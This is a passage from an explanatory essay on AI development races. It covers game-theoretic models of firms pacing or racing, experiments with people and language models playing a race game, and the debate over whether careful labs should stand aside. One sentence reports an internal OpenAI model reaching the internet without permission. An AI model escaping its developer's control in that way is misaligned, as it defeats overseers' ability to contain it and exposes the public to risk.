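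These calculations treat every round as a fresh start, so a catastrophe lowers the players' payoffs but the game continues, whereas a real catastrophe could end it. Real developers can also choose among many speeds, and their positions carry over from one round to the next.

### A race that firms can slow at any moment

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time.

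A *safety threshold* represents how much capability the world can handle, given the state of alignment research or of institutions. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. The *frontier* is the capability of the leading firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a *hazard*, λ, the rate at which disaster occurs if it hasn't already. The hazard never falls, and may rise, as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

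Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its own progress therefore raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. They discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose the firms start level on the threshold. If both *pace*, they advance at speed g and stay on it. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any danger. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard acts like an extra discount. With a constant hazard, and profits that start at 1, these paths are worth:

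- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace
- 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race

Pacing gives the firms at least as high a payoff as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), that is, when the danger λ is at least as large as the growth they give up by pacing.

For example, let α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.2, with time in years. Profits grow at 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both pace, so the cutoff hazard is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year.

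If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. It averages the hazard over the whole race, giving more weight to the early years. With the numbers above, if the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.93 percentage points with each year of racing, the effective hazard is about 5%.

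### Why a better outcome may not be an equilibrium

At a hazard of 10%, mutual pacing is worth 6.67 to each firm and mutual racing is worth 5. But a firm that slows down alone loses profits without reducing the danger, because its rival still sets the frontier. So if one firm races, the other's best response is to race too.

Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, and compare two patterns of play. In the racing pattern, both firms always race. In the pacing pattern, firms that are tied at the threshold stay on it. If one gets ahead, the other chases it at full speed, and the leader chooses whatever maximizes its payoff in response. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing and keeps racing therefore gets the same payoff as if both firms had always raced.

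There are three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms pacing forever.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both patterns are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, the pacing pattern is an equilibrium and the racing pattern isn't.

In the worked example the cutoffs are 5% and 15%:

| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Patterns that are equilibria |
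|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.69 | 6.67 | Racing |
| 10% | 5.00 | 6.67 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 3.33 | 6.67 | Pacing |

Pacing fails in the first region because a firm that races gets at least the payoff it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does. The middle region resembles a stag hunt.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, to 2% and 6% if g is 0.8 instead of 0.5. But if the hazard rises steadily from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

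Grim trigger also works in this model. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, two firms can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure, provided pacing is worth at least as much as racing. This is the same lower cutoff as before. The firms don't need to put any separate minimum weight on the future, because each sees the other's progress immediately and a cheater never gets a round of unanswered racing.

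Firms that remember the past could also take turns, with one racing while the other waits. In part of the middle region (a hazard between 5% and 10% in the example), this can be more profitable than pacing because a firm's profits rise fastest when its rival isn't racing. But it repeatedly exposes everyone to danger, so the most profitable form of cooperation may not be the safest.

Even where pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may start level but already above the threshold. They can pause until safety catches up, but their existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. At a hazard of 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if safety catches up in less than about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, both firms race forever under the pacing pattern.

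### Slowing down while the other races

A leader may hold back even though the follower is racing. Suppose that the leader is on the threshold and one year of full-speed development ahead. If it slows to the speed of safety, the follower takes two years to draw level. Until then there is no danger, because the frontier stays on the threshold. The leader's payoff depends on what happens next:

| Hazard | Leader keeps racing | Leader slows, then both race once level | Leader slows, then both pace once level |
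|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.00 | 4.61 | 5.62 |
| 20% | 3.33 | 3.60 | 5.62 |

At a 10% hazard, the leader should slow down if it expects the follower to pace after catching up, but not if it expects the follower to race on. At 20%, it should slow down even if the race then resumes, because two safe years are worth the lost lead. At the upper cutoff, the leader compares the hazard only with its own lost growth, (1 − g)α. The follower races whatever the leader does, so its effect on the leader's profits, β, drops out of the decision.

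In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lead makes the leader less willing to wait. At a 10% hazard, a leader more than about two years ahead does better by racing forever, because the follower's progress would reduce its profits for too long before the two could pace together. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a bigger advantage makes a leader more willing to join a mutual pause. That leader risks only its chance of winning by pausing, while the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model loses profits every day that its rival gains on it.

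The other result about acting alone is that every equilibrium, including those that use threats based on past behaviour, guarantees each firm a minimum payoff and limits the probability of disaster by any given date. When one firm pauses and its rival pulls ahead, the rival has a valuable business that a disaster would destroy. It could let safety catch up and pace for a while, and it won't accept an equilibrium that gives it less than this option. This limits how dangerously it can behave, which also protects the firm that paused, since the same disaster would end both firms' profits. Repeating the argument from a later point, for either firm, raises the minimum.

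Fudenberg and Koh prove this only for cases where firms are impatient (r is greater than α) and safety advances at more than half the maximum speed. The worked example meets neither condition. The floor may also be no higher than what a firm could secure by racing. And the rival has to believe in the danger, because a firm that put the hazard at zero would have no reason to wait for safety.

### What hidden progress does to pacing

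AI companies use new models internally before they release them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model becomes visible to the rival only after a lag, L, and that it starts to earn profits and create danger at the same time. A firm can therefore race unseen for that long. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps.

Below the lower cutoff, pacing can't last with any lag. Above the upper one, it can last with every lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even against a rival that never responds. In between, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the worked example, the limits are:

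| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 4 months |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 4.1 years |

So secrecy matters most when the danger only just outweighs the lost growth. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, follow their internal research. Knowing a rival's capabilities helps here because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, whereas in the one-shot models described earlier, such knowledge often made the race more dangerous.

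The assumption that only released models are dangerous is doubtful. The OpenAI model that reached the internet without permission in 2026 was internal. If hidden models can cause a disaster, a cheater puts both firms at risk before its rival can respond.

Detection matters even more if firms can't restart. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and that the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go past the point at which a firm would stop even if it thought its rival's technology would never improve again.

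Competition can still make firms continue development for much longer than a firm without a serious rival would. In one of the paper's examples, market shares depend on who has the better technology, and the hazard starts at 20% a year and rises. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 years of development, but two competitors can continue for up to 3.5 years. If they split the market evenly regardless of who had the better technology, both would stop after one year.

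If news of a stop arrives late, each firm would rather stop second, because the first to stop falls behind and remains exposed to the danger until its rival notices and stops too. When detection is slow enough, the firms can settle into an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Both eventually stop if detection is fast enough and profits meet some further conditions, and the average overshoot is then roughly proportional to the delay.

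Faster detection can also backfire if the firms doubt each other's rationality. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate levels of trust, it can first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can count on a quick response. Partial improvements in monitoring could therefore do harm, but this depends on stopping being permanent, and a company that has only paused can resume racing if nobody follows.

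### How far the assumptions hold

The model has only two firms, but a real pause would need more participants. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, quoted in Lawfare, require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop together. Extending the formulas suggests that additional rivals make joint racing less attractive but no easier to escape. If a third firm lowered the others' profits as much as the second does, profits in the worked example would shrink when all three raced, so the firms would earn more by pacing at any hazard. But the upper cutoff would still be 15%, because it depends only on what a firm gains from its own progress.

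The model's hazard covers only disasters that end both firms' profits. An AI-assisted attack that killed many people but left the companies in business wouldn't count, so the hazard the firms respond to could be much smaller than the danger to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society.

Even a large risk may not be enough to make firms pace in a booming industry, because the lower cutoff rises with the growth they give up. Suppose profits would double every year if both firms raced, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The cutoff is then a hazard of about 0.35, or a 29% chance of disaster in the first year. Firms would also have to discount the future very heavily for the calculation to make sense. The lab chiefs who put the risk at 10% or more were not giving annual figures, so on these numbers self-interest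 alone would not get their companies to pace.

*Danger from the frontier alone.* In the model, a follower's technology adds no risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead gives each of two countries its own hazard. A two-year mutual pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country itself finishes, the risk is 79%, almost as high as the 80% from an immediate race. In that case, a leader's restraint achieves much less.

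*Safety progress at a fixed speed.* Companies can choose how much safety research to do. In Gan's model, quadrupling safety research's share of computing power makes learning about safety 1.5 times as fast. If companies moved resources from capabilities to safety during a slowdown, g would rise and pacing would become easier to sustain. But g could fall if researchers need more capable models to learn anything new. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms also know where the threshold is, whereas real companies would have to agree on how to recognise it.

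The maximum speed is also fixed in their model, but a company that keeps buying chips during a pause could later move faster. Gan studies how this affects an agreement between two countries. At the start of the pause, a follower that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If computing power doubles every six months, the follower would need only 8.6 months after a year of mutual restraint, and 5.7 after two years. The visible gap between them stays the same, but the leader has less time to discover a secret advance and respond.

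In Gan's main example, T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1 in the notation used here. To deter cheating, monitoring must have at least a 32% chance of catching it in time. That figure is (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio as in the condition for grim trigger, with the chance of being caught in place of the weight on the future. As the available time shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs each country more than it gains from cooperating.

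Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, the agreement could last 25.5 months. Countries that are more evenly matched have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost the two could never sustain an agreement.

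Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are much less reliable than the direction of the effect. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. With these numbers, a leader that paused for the full three years would still finish first.

A threat to resume racing can also be too dangerous to carry out. In the scenario on which Gan bases the model, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the risks are that high, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After about six months of safety research, the risk of racing would be low enough to make the threat believable. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement could then hold only until a little after the tenth month.

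## How people and language models play the race in experiments

In the models so far, developers work out their best response and play it, which real people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired strangers online to play rival companies in a short race for small amounts of real money.

### The rules of the game

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each got £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race.

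In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Players also earned points, worth 2 pence each. If both played Safe, each got 1 point, and if both played Unsafe, each got 2. If only one played Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. After every round, both players saw what the other had done and who was ahead.

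The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, which gives an average of nine rounds. (The instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten.) Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. At a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Tied players each faced the same kind of risk, but a player who lost the race faced none.

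If each player picked one move and stuck to it, their average earnings would be as follows:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The game would be a prisoner's dilemma at a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%, but the researchers didn't test any value in that range. Players could change their moves during the race, which makes Safe play harder to sustain than it appears from the table. A single Unsafe move beats an opponent who always plays Safe, and even at the 90% maximum, one Unsafe move in nine rounds carries only a 10% risk of a setback.

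### What people did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time at the 10% maximum and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect their moves. The results supported neither prediction.

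The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people had played the other two. Unsafe play was more common in it, but about 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference in unsafe play between the versions is not statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

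Earlier moves were better predictors. The table uses the most detailed regression to estimate how often a player would choose Unsafe if they would otherwise do so half the time. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| What had happened | Chance of playing Unsafe | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's last move was Unsafe | 65% | 0.002 |
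| The player was one step behind | 57% | 0.048 |
| The player's own first move was Unsafe | 55% | About 0.06 |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the opponent's last move. The 65% figure is for players whose own last move was Safe, and it rises to 73% if their own last move was Unsafe too. But the analysis the researchers planned in advance gives a weaker result, 57% instead of 65%, with a p-value just above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

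The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 57% in the table applies only when both players' last moves were Safe. Players who were behind and had just played Unsafe were, if anything, slightly less likely to play Unsafe again. The effect of being behind also loses statistical significance if the regression leaves out players' first moves. The true effect might be stronger than the estimate, because people who like Unsafe moves tend to get ahead by making them. Still, the results only modestly support the theoretical prediction that players who are behind take more risks.

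The researchers found all three patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. They also warn that the regression can't show that one player's move caused the other's, since each move depends on everything that came before it.

### Which strategies survive

To interpret these results, the researchers built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. It has four strategies:

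- Always Safe is a CooperateBot.
- Always Unsafe is a DefectBot.
- Conditionally Safe is tit-for-tat.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe is tit-for-tat with an Unsafe first move.

Players in the model sometimes compare their earnings with another player's, and they are more likely to copy that player's strategy if it earned more. They also occasionally switch strategies at random.

When earnings strongly influence copying, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at the 10% maximum, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the model and found that it predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels.

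The large drop between 60% and 90% comes from a difference in the first move alone. Two players who copy each other after the first move will play Unsafe until the end if both open with Unsafe, and will never play it if both open with Safe.

Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat it.

When the risk of a setback is 90%, Conditionally Safe does well partly because losing the race protects it from the setback. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it loses the prize but avoids any risk of a setback. In a nine-round race it earns 16.6 points, while the winner averages only 11.8 because of the 90% chance of losing everything. This protection may not apply to AI, because in most models of an AI catastrophe the loser of the race is also exposed.

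People played Unsafe equally often at 60% and 90%, which isn't what the model predicts. The model comes close to the data only when earnings have little influence on copying. At the best-fitting setting, a player who meets someone earning 50 points more copies them 62% of the time, compared with 50% if their earnings are equal. So although the model shows that conditional strategies can do well in this race, it doesn't explain much about why people played as they did.

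### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues ran the game with language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Their main comparison covers seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google. Most are small, cheap versions, although the paper's title calls them frontier models.

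Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Responses to risk also varied widely. For five of the models, the researchers give the share of Unsafe moves at each level:

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
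| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was more extreme still. It played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest level and almost never at the highest.

Each model's play was also less varied than people's. A clustering algorithm sorted the records of play into 11 common patterns and left some unsorted. People showed all 11 patterns, but every Claude Opus 5 record fell into two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Some of this difference is to be expected, because sixty records from one model are more like many games by one person than games by sixty people, and each model played only against itself.

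A model can play Unsafe about as often as people do without choosing its moves the way they do. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was two percentage points from the human average, but its opponent's last move was of little use in predicting its next one, whereas for people that was the best predictor. Claude Sonnet 5 was most like people in this respect, though it played Unsafe far less often than they did.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no effect on their play. But the description in the prompt works more like an instruction than a personality, so it isn't equivalent to a person's attitude to risk.

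It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly in only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time. When the researchers changed the story but kept the rules the same, its share of Unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third.

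The researchers also ran races between three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. Neither became steadily more or less safe as the race got bigger:

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

These figures can't isolate the effect of having more rivals, because adding rivals also changes the payoffs. The companies share a fixed 4 points per round, and each Safe move costs 1. If everyone plays Safe, each company gains a third of a point per round in a three-company race, breaks even in a four-company race, and loses 0.2 points per round in a five-company race.

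When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when it was last. That fits the idea that laggards take more risks, but position made little difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe. When the prompt described a risk-taking executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often in the lead than in last place, possibly because Unsafe moves had put it in the lead.

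### How much depends on the developer, version and wording

Two larger studies suggest that these differences between models extend beyond the race game. *GT-HarmBench* asks language models to advise people facing dilemmas. In one, two competing technology companies must each decide whether to delay a system for managing power grids until its alignment work is finished. The researchers asked each of 15 models to advise both sides in 490 prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended cooperation to both sides in 98% of them, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. The figure was 79% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 44% for its later GPT-5.1.

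Wording mattered about as much as the choice of model. On average, the models recommended defection to both sides in 32% of these dilemmas. When given only the payoffs, without the stories, they did so in 91%.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In the games that test cooperation, the share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those two models faced different sets of opponents, which may explain part of the gap. Among the 16 models that all played one another, the range was still at least 1.5% to 57%.

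Newer versions cooperated more in some model families and less in others. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Models from different developers also responded differently to a known last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

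GPT-5 Nano's results show how hard it is to call a model cooperative or uncooperative in general. It was the least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models and recommended cooperation to both sides in about half of the *GT-HarmBench* dilemmas. Yet it was the safest of the seven models tested in the race, possibly because a Safe move there also protects the player's own prize and so can reflect caution as well as cooperation.

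Results like these matter for AI companies that take strategic advice from language models or let the models act for them, but are poor evidence of how the companies' leaders would behave.

### What carries over to real developers

People respond to Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves of their own, and this is the finding most likely to hold outside the experiment. Many people also played something like tit-for-tat in earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so the pattern doesn't depend on the story about AI. The share of Unsafe moves is much less informative because it depends on the payoffs the researchers chose.

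The players were competing for only £2. A chief executive who could lose a company might be more careful than they were, or might care far more about winning. The players were also anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect after the race. The heads of AI companies know one another and expect to keep dealing with each other, which could make restraint easier if they trust each other and harder if they don't.

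Players couldn't negotiate, sign an agreement or call in an inspector, all of which might have helped them hold back. But talking doesn't always help. When *GT-HarmBench* told models in a game of chicken that the other side had promised to swerve, the models often went straight, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26%. The race experiment also made cooperation easier in one respect, because players saw their opponent's moves as soon as each round ended, whereas AI companies can hide their progress for months.

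The researchers also fixed the payoffs and showed each player their exact risk on the screen, whereas real developers disagree about the danger. A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who suffered it, so the results can't show whether people would give up a chance of winning to prevent a disaster that would also harm their rivals and everyone else.

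## Restraint when rivals are expected to keep racing

If a developer is sure that its rival will race regardless, then in the W, L, C model it does better by racing too, as long as it prefers winning to losing (L is below W). Its choice doesn't change the risk of catastrophe, but if no catastrophe occurs, racing gives it an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss. With W = 1, L = −1 and C = 9, racing is still better at a 90% risk of catastrophe, where it is worth −8.1 and standing aside is worth −8.2.

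The result assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. This would be reasonable if any superintelligence built in the next few years were about equally likely to be safe, no matter who built it or how fast. But if competition leads developers to cut back on safety, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a second racer raises the risk.

### How much danger a second racer must add

Let p1 be the probability of catastrophe if the rival races alone, and p2 the probability if both race. Standing aside is better when

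(1 − p1)L − p1C > (1 − p2)(W + L)/2 − p2C.

If p1 = 20% and L = −1, with W = 1 and C = 9 as before, the left side is −0.8 − 1.8 = −2.6. On the right, winning and losing are equally likely and their values cancel, which leaves −9p2. So standing aside is better if p2 is above 2.6/9, or about 29%. If L is instead 0.5, meaning that a rival's safe AI would be half as good for the developer as its own, the left side is −1.4 and the right side is 0.75 − 9.75p2. Standing aside is then better if p2 is above about 22%.

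Rearranging the condition shows how much risk the second racer must add:

p2 − p1 > (1 − p1)(W − L)/(W + L + 2C).

| Value of a rival's safe win (L) | Standing aside is better if p2 is above |
|---|---|
| −3 | 40% |
| −1 | 29% |
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 20% |

In the bottom row, the developer doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, so any added risk is a reason to stay out. The size of C also matters. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a developer with L = −1 should stay out when its participation adds more than about 0.8 percentage points to the risk.

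A developer can't justify racing just by showing that its rival won't stop. It also needs to estimate how much its own participation changes the danger, and nobody has measured that.

### What changes the estimate

Pressure from a close competitor could make p2 much higher than p1. In the worked example from the 2013 model, the leader cut its safety to 25% only because a laggard was threatening to overtake it. If the laggard had withdrawn, the leader could have taken every precaution, and the risk would have fallen from 75% to zero. But withdrawing helps less when other rivals remain. Under the same model's no-information formula, with an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the risk falls from 60% to 50% when one of five developers leaves.

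A second racer could also add to the risk by building a dangerous system of its own. If the winner's and loser's systems each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 36%, which is above every threshold in the table except the 40% for L = −3.

Copying matters most when the developer is in the lead. If real rivals depend on copying the frontier as heavily as the follower does in Gan's two-country model, a leader that stops also slows them down, and p1 may fall because everyone has more time to work on safety. If they depend on it very little, stopping mainly changes who builds advanced AI first.

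How bad a rival's success would be depends on the rival. Someone at an American company might put L close to W for another American company and far below zero for the Chinese government. That person could reasonably favour standing aside in the first race and competing in the second. With p1 at 20%, adding 5 percentage points to the risk would justify standing aside if L is 0, but not if it is −1.

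A developer's position also affects whether it should stand aside. With L = −1, a leader that would win 80% of the time should do so only if p2 is above about 33%. For a follower that would win 20% of the time, the threshold is about 24%, because it gives up less by stopping. This supports the advice in *Pause from Behind* that the developer in second place should pause. But if rivals copy the frontier, the leader can slow the race more than the follower can by stopping.

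Finally, a careful competitor might make its rivals safer. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. If the effect were strong enough, p2 would be lower than p1, and a developer that preferred to win would never gain by standing aside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also induces others to race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company can spread good practices even from second place or joint first.

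### SURA, Plan A and Plan C

Most of the people who defend staying in the race don't claim that a race is a good way to build AI. Alexander prefers a global pause, and his argument is about what to do if that fails. He sorts a longer list of strategies by the AI Futures Project into two groups:

- *Plan A* is to work for a global pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades. People would use the time to research alignment, find ways to increase human intelligence, or make the pause strong enough to last indefinitely.
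- *Plan C* is for a world in which the race continues. The leading companies, if they take alignment seriously, agree to pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't. They "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before that company overtakes them.

Preparing for Plan A means raising public awareness, educating politicians and developing the technology to verify a treaty. Preparing for Plan C means that the careful companies get as far ahead as possible, build strong alignment teams, and make sure they really will stop when the time comes. Alexander writes that people in AI safety expected to need Plan C until about 2023, when ChatGPT made the public more aware of AI and Plan A began to look more likely. He thinks they have since moved too far towards relying on Plan A alone.

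Alexander opposes SURA, the "stop unilaterally" position, which applies to employees and countries as well as companies. In his full definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, employees who take alignment seriously should quit, even if they work on alignment or think their employer is better than its competitors, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries continue. The definition also includes having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Alexander argues that SURA sacrifices the chance of carrying out Plan C for at most a tiny improvement in the chance of Plan A.

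The last part of the definition makes SURA easier to attack. The definition excludes, for example, the pauses Irving defends, which end if nobody responds. But it does cover a company that permanently stands aside while its rival races, and the p1 and p2 condition applies to that choice.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that the world as a whole should pursue Plan A while preparing for Plan C, and that Plan C may account for a large share of the futures that go well. But he denies that the two plans usually conflict. He argues that raising awareness, educating politicians and persuading companies to take alignment seriously would all help both plans, though to different degrees. He thinks extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C but expects, with a lot of uncertainty, that reasonable versions would help it on balance.

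Part of the disagreement is about which analogy fits. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander compares SURA to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. In those cases surrender leaves the other side in control, and the defender's weapons needn't endanger everyone. Pace describes a social network so addictive that its users are dying, and a second group that builds an equally deadly competitor, planning to make it safe once everybody has joined. In Alexander's analogies, L is low and a second contestant adds little risk, while in Pace's the second contestant is as dangerous as the first. The analogies can't settle the argument because each relies on an assumption about how p2 compares with p1.

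### Would someone less careful take the place?

The leaders of AI companies often say that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors, as Nate Soares summarises their defence in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). The argument assumes that if a careful company left, someone less careful would take its customers, staff and investors.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the rival races alone, 25% if a careful company races against it, and 30% if a careless one does. Someone who only wants to prevent a catastrophe should want the careful company to leave if there is less than a 50% chance that a careless one will take its place. At exactly 50%, the average risk after it leaves is 25%, the same as if it had stayed.

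A new company would need a great deal of computing power and money to reach the frontier, so existing followers may be more likely to move up. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, makes this version of the argument. Decker argues that safety measures take money and time, so companies can adopt them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he says, the companies behind would catch up, leading to riskier strategies.

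Decker is right that a lead can allow a developer to be safer, and in the 2013 model the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead. But a follower that catches up with a leader that has stopped doesn't necessarily reach dangerous AI any sooner, and may reach it later if it had been copying the leader. The leader's exit raises the risk only if the follower's AI is dangerous enough to outweigh both the extra time and the reduced competitive pressure.

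This is a harder test than being safer than the competition. Suppose again that the rival's AI has a 20% risk of catastrophe if it races alone, and that competition raises this to 30%. If each developer has an even chance of winning, joining the race reduces the overall risk only if the careful developer's AI has a risk below 10%. An AI with a 25% risk would still be safer than the rival's, but joining would raise the overall risk from 20% to 27.5%. If competition raised the rival's risk to 40% or more, joining couldn't reduce the overall risk even if the careful developer's AI were perfectly safe.

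A company that also wants to win will accept much more risk. If L = −1 and the rival's risk is 30%, the company does better by racing as long as its own risk is below 28%. When its own risk is between 10% and 28%, racing is in its interest even though its participation makes a catastrophe more likely.

A small error in a developer's estimate of its own risk can reverse the conclusion about whether it should join the race. A developer that puts its own risk at 5% would expect to lower the overall risk from 20% to 17.5% by joining. If its real risk is 15%, joining raises the overall risk to 22.5%. Developers have reasons to underestimate their own risk, because they know their own safety work best and make money from continuing. Several competing developers may each believe they are the safest, but at most one can be right.

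There is some evidence that real companies differ in safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long criticism of the company, grants that Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in ordinary ways, and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. However, the differences between today's models may not last once models are much more capable. Mowshowitz thinks that even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, both companies' systems would be very dangerous, and the more careful company's safety advantage would do little to offset the pressure it adds to the race.

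### Does safety research need frontier models?

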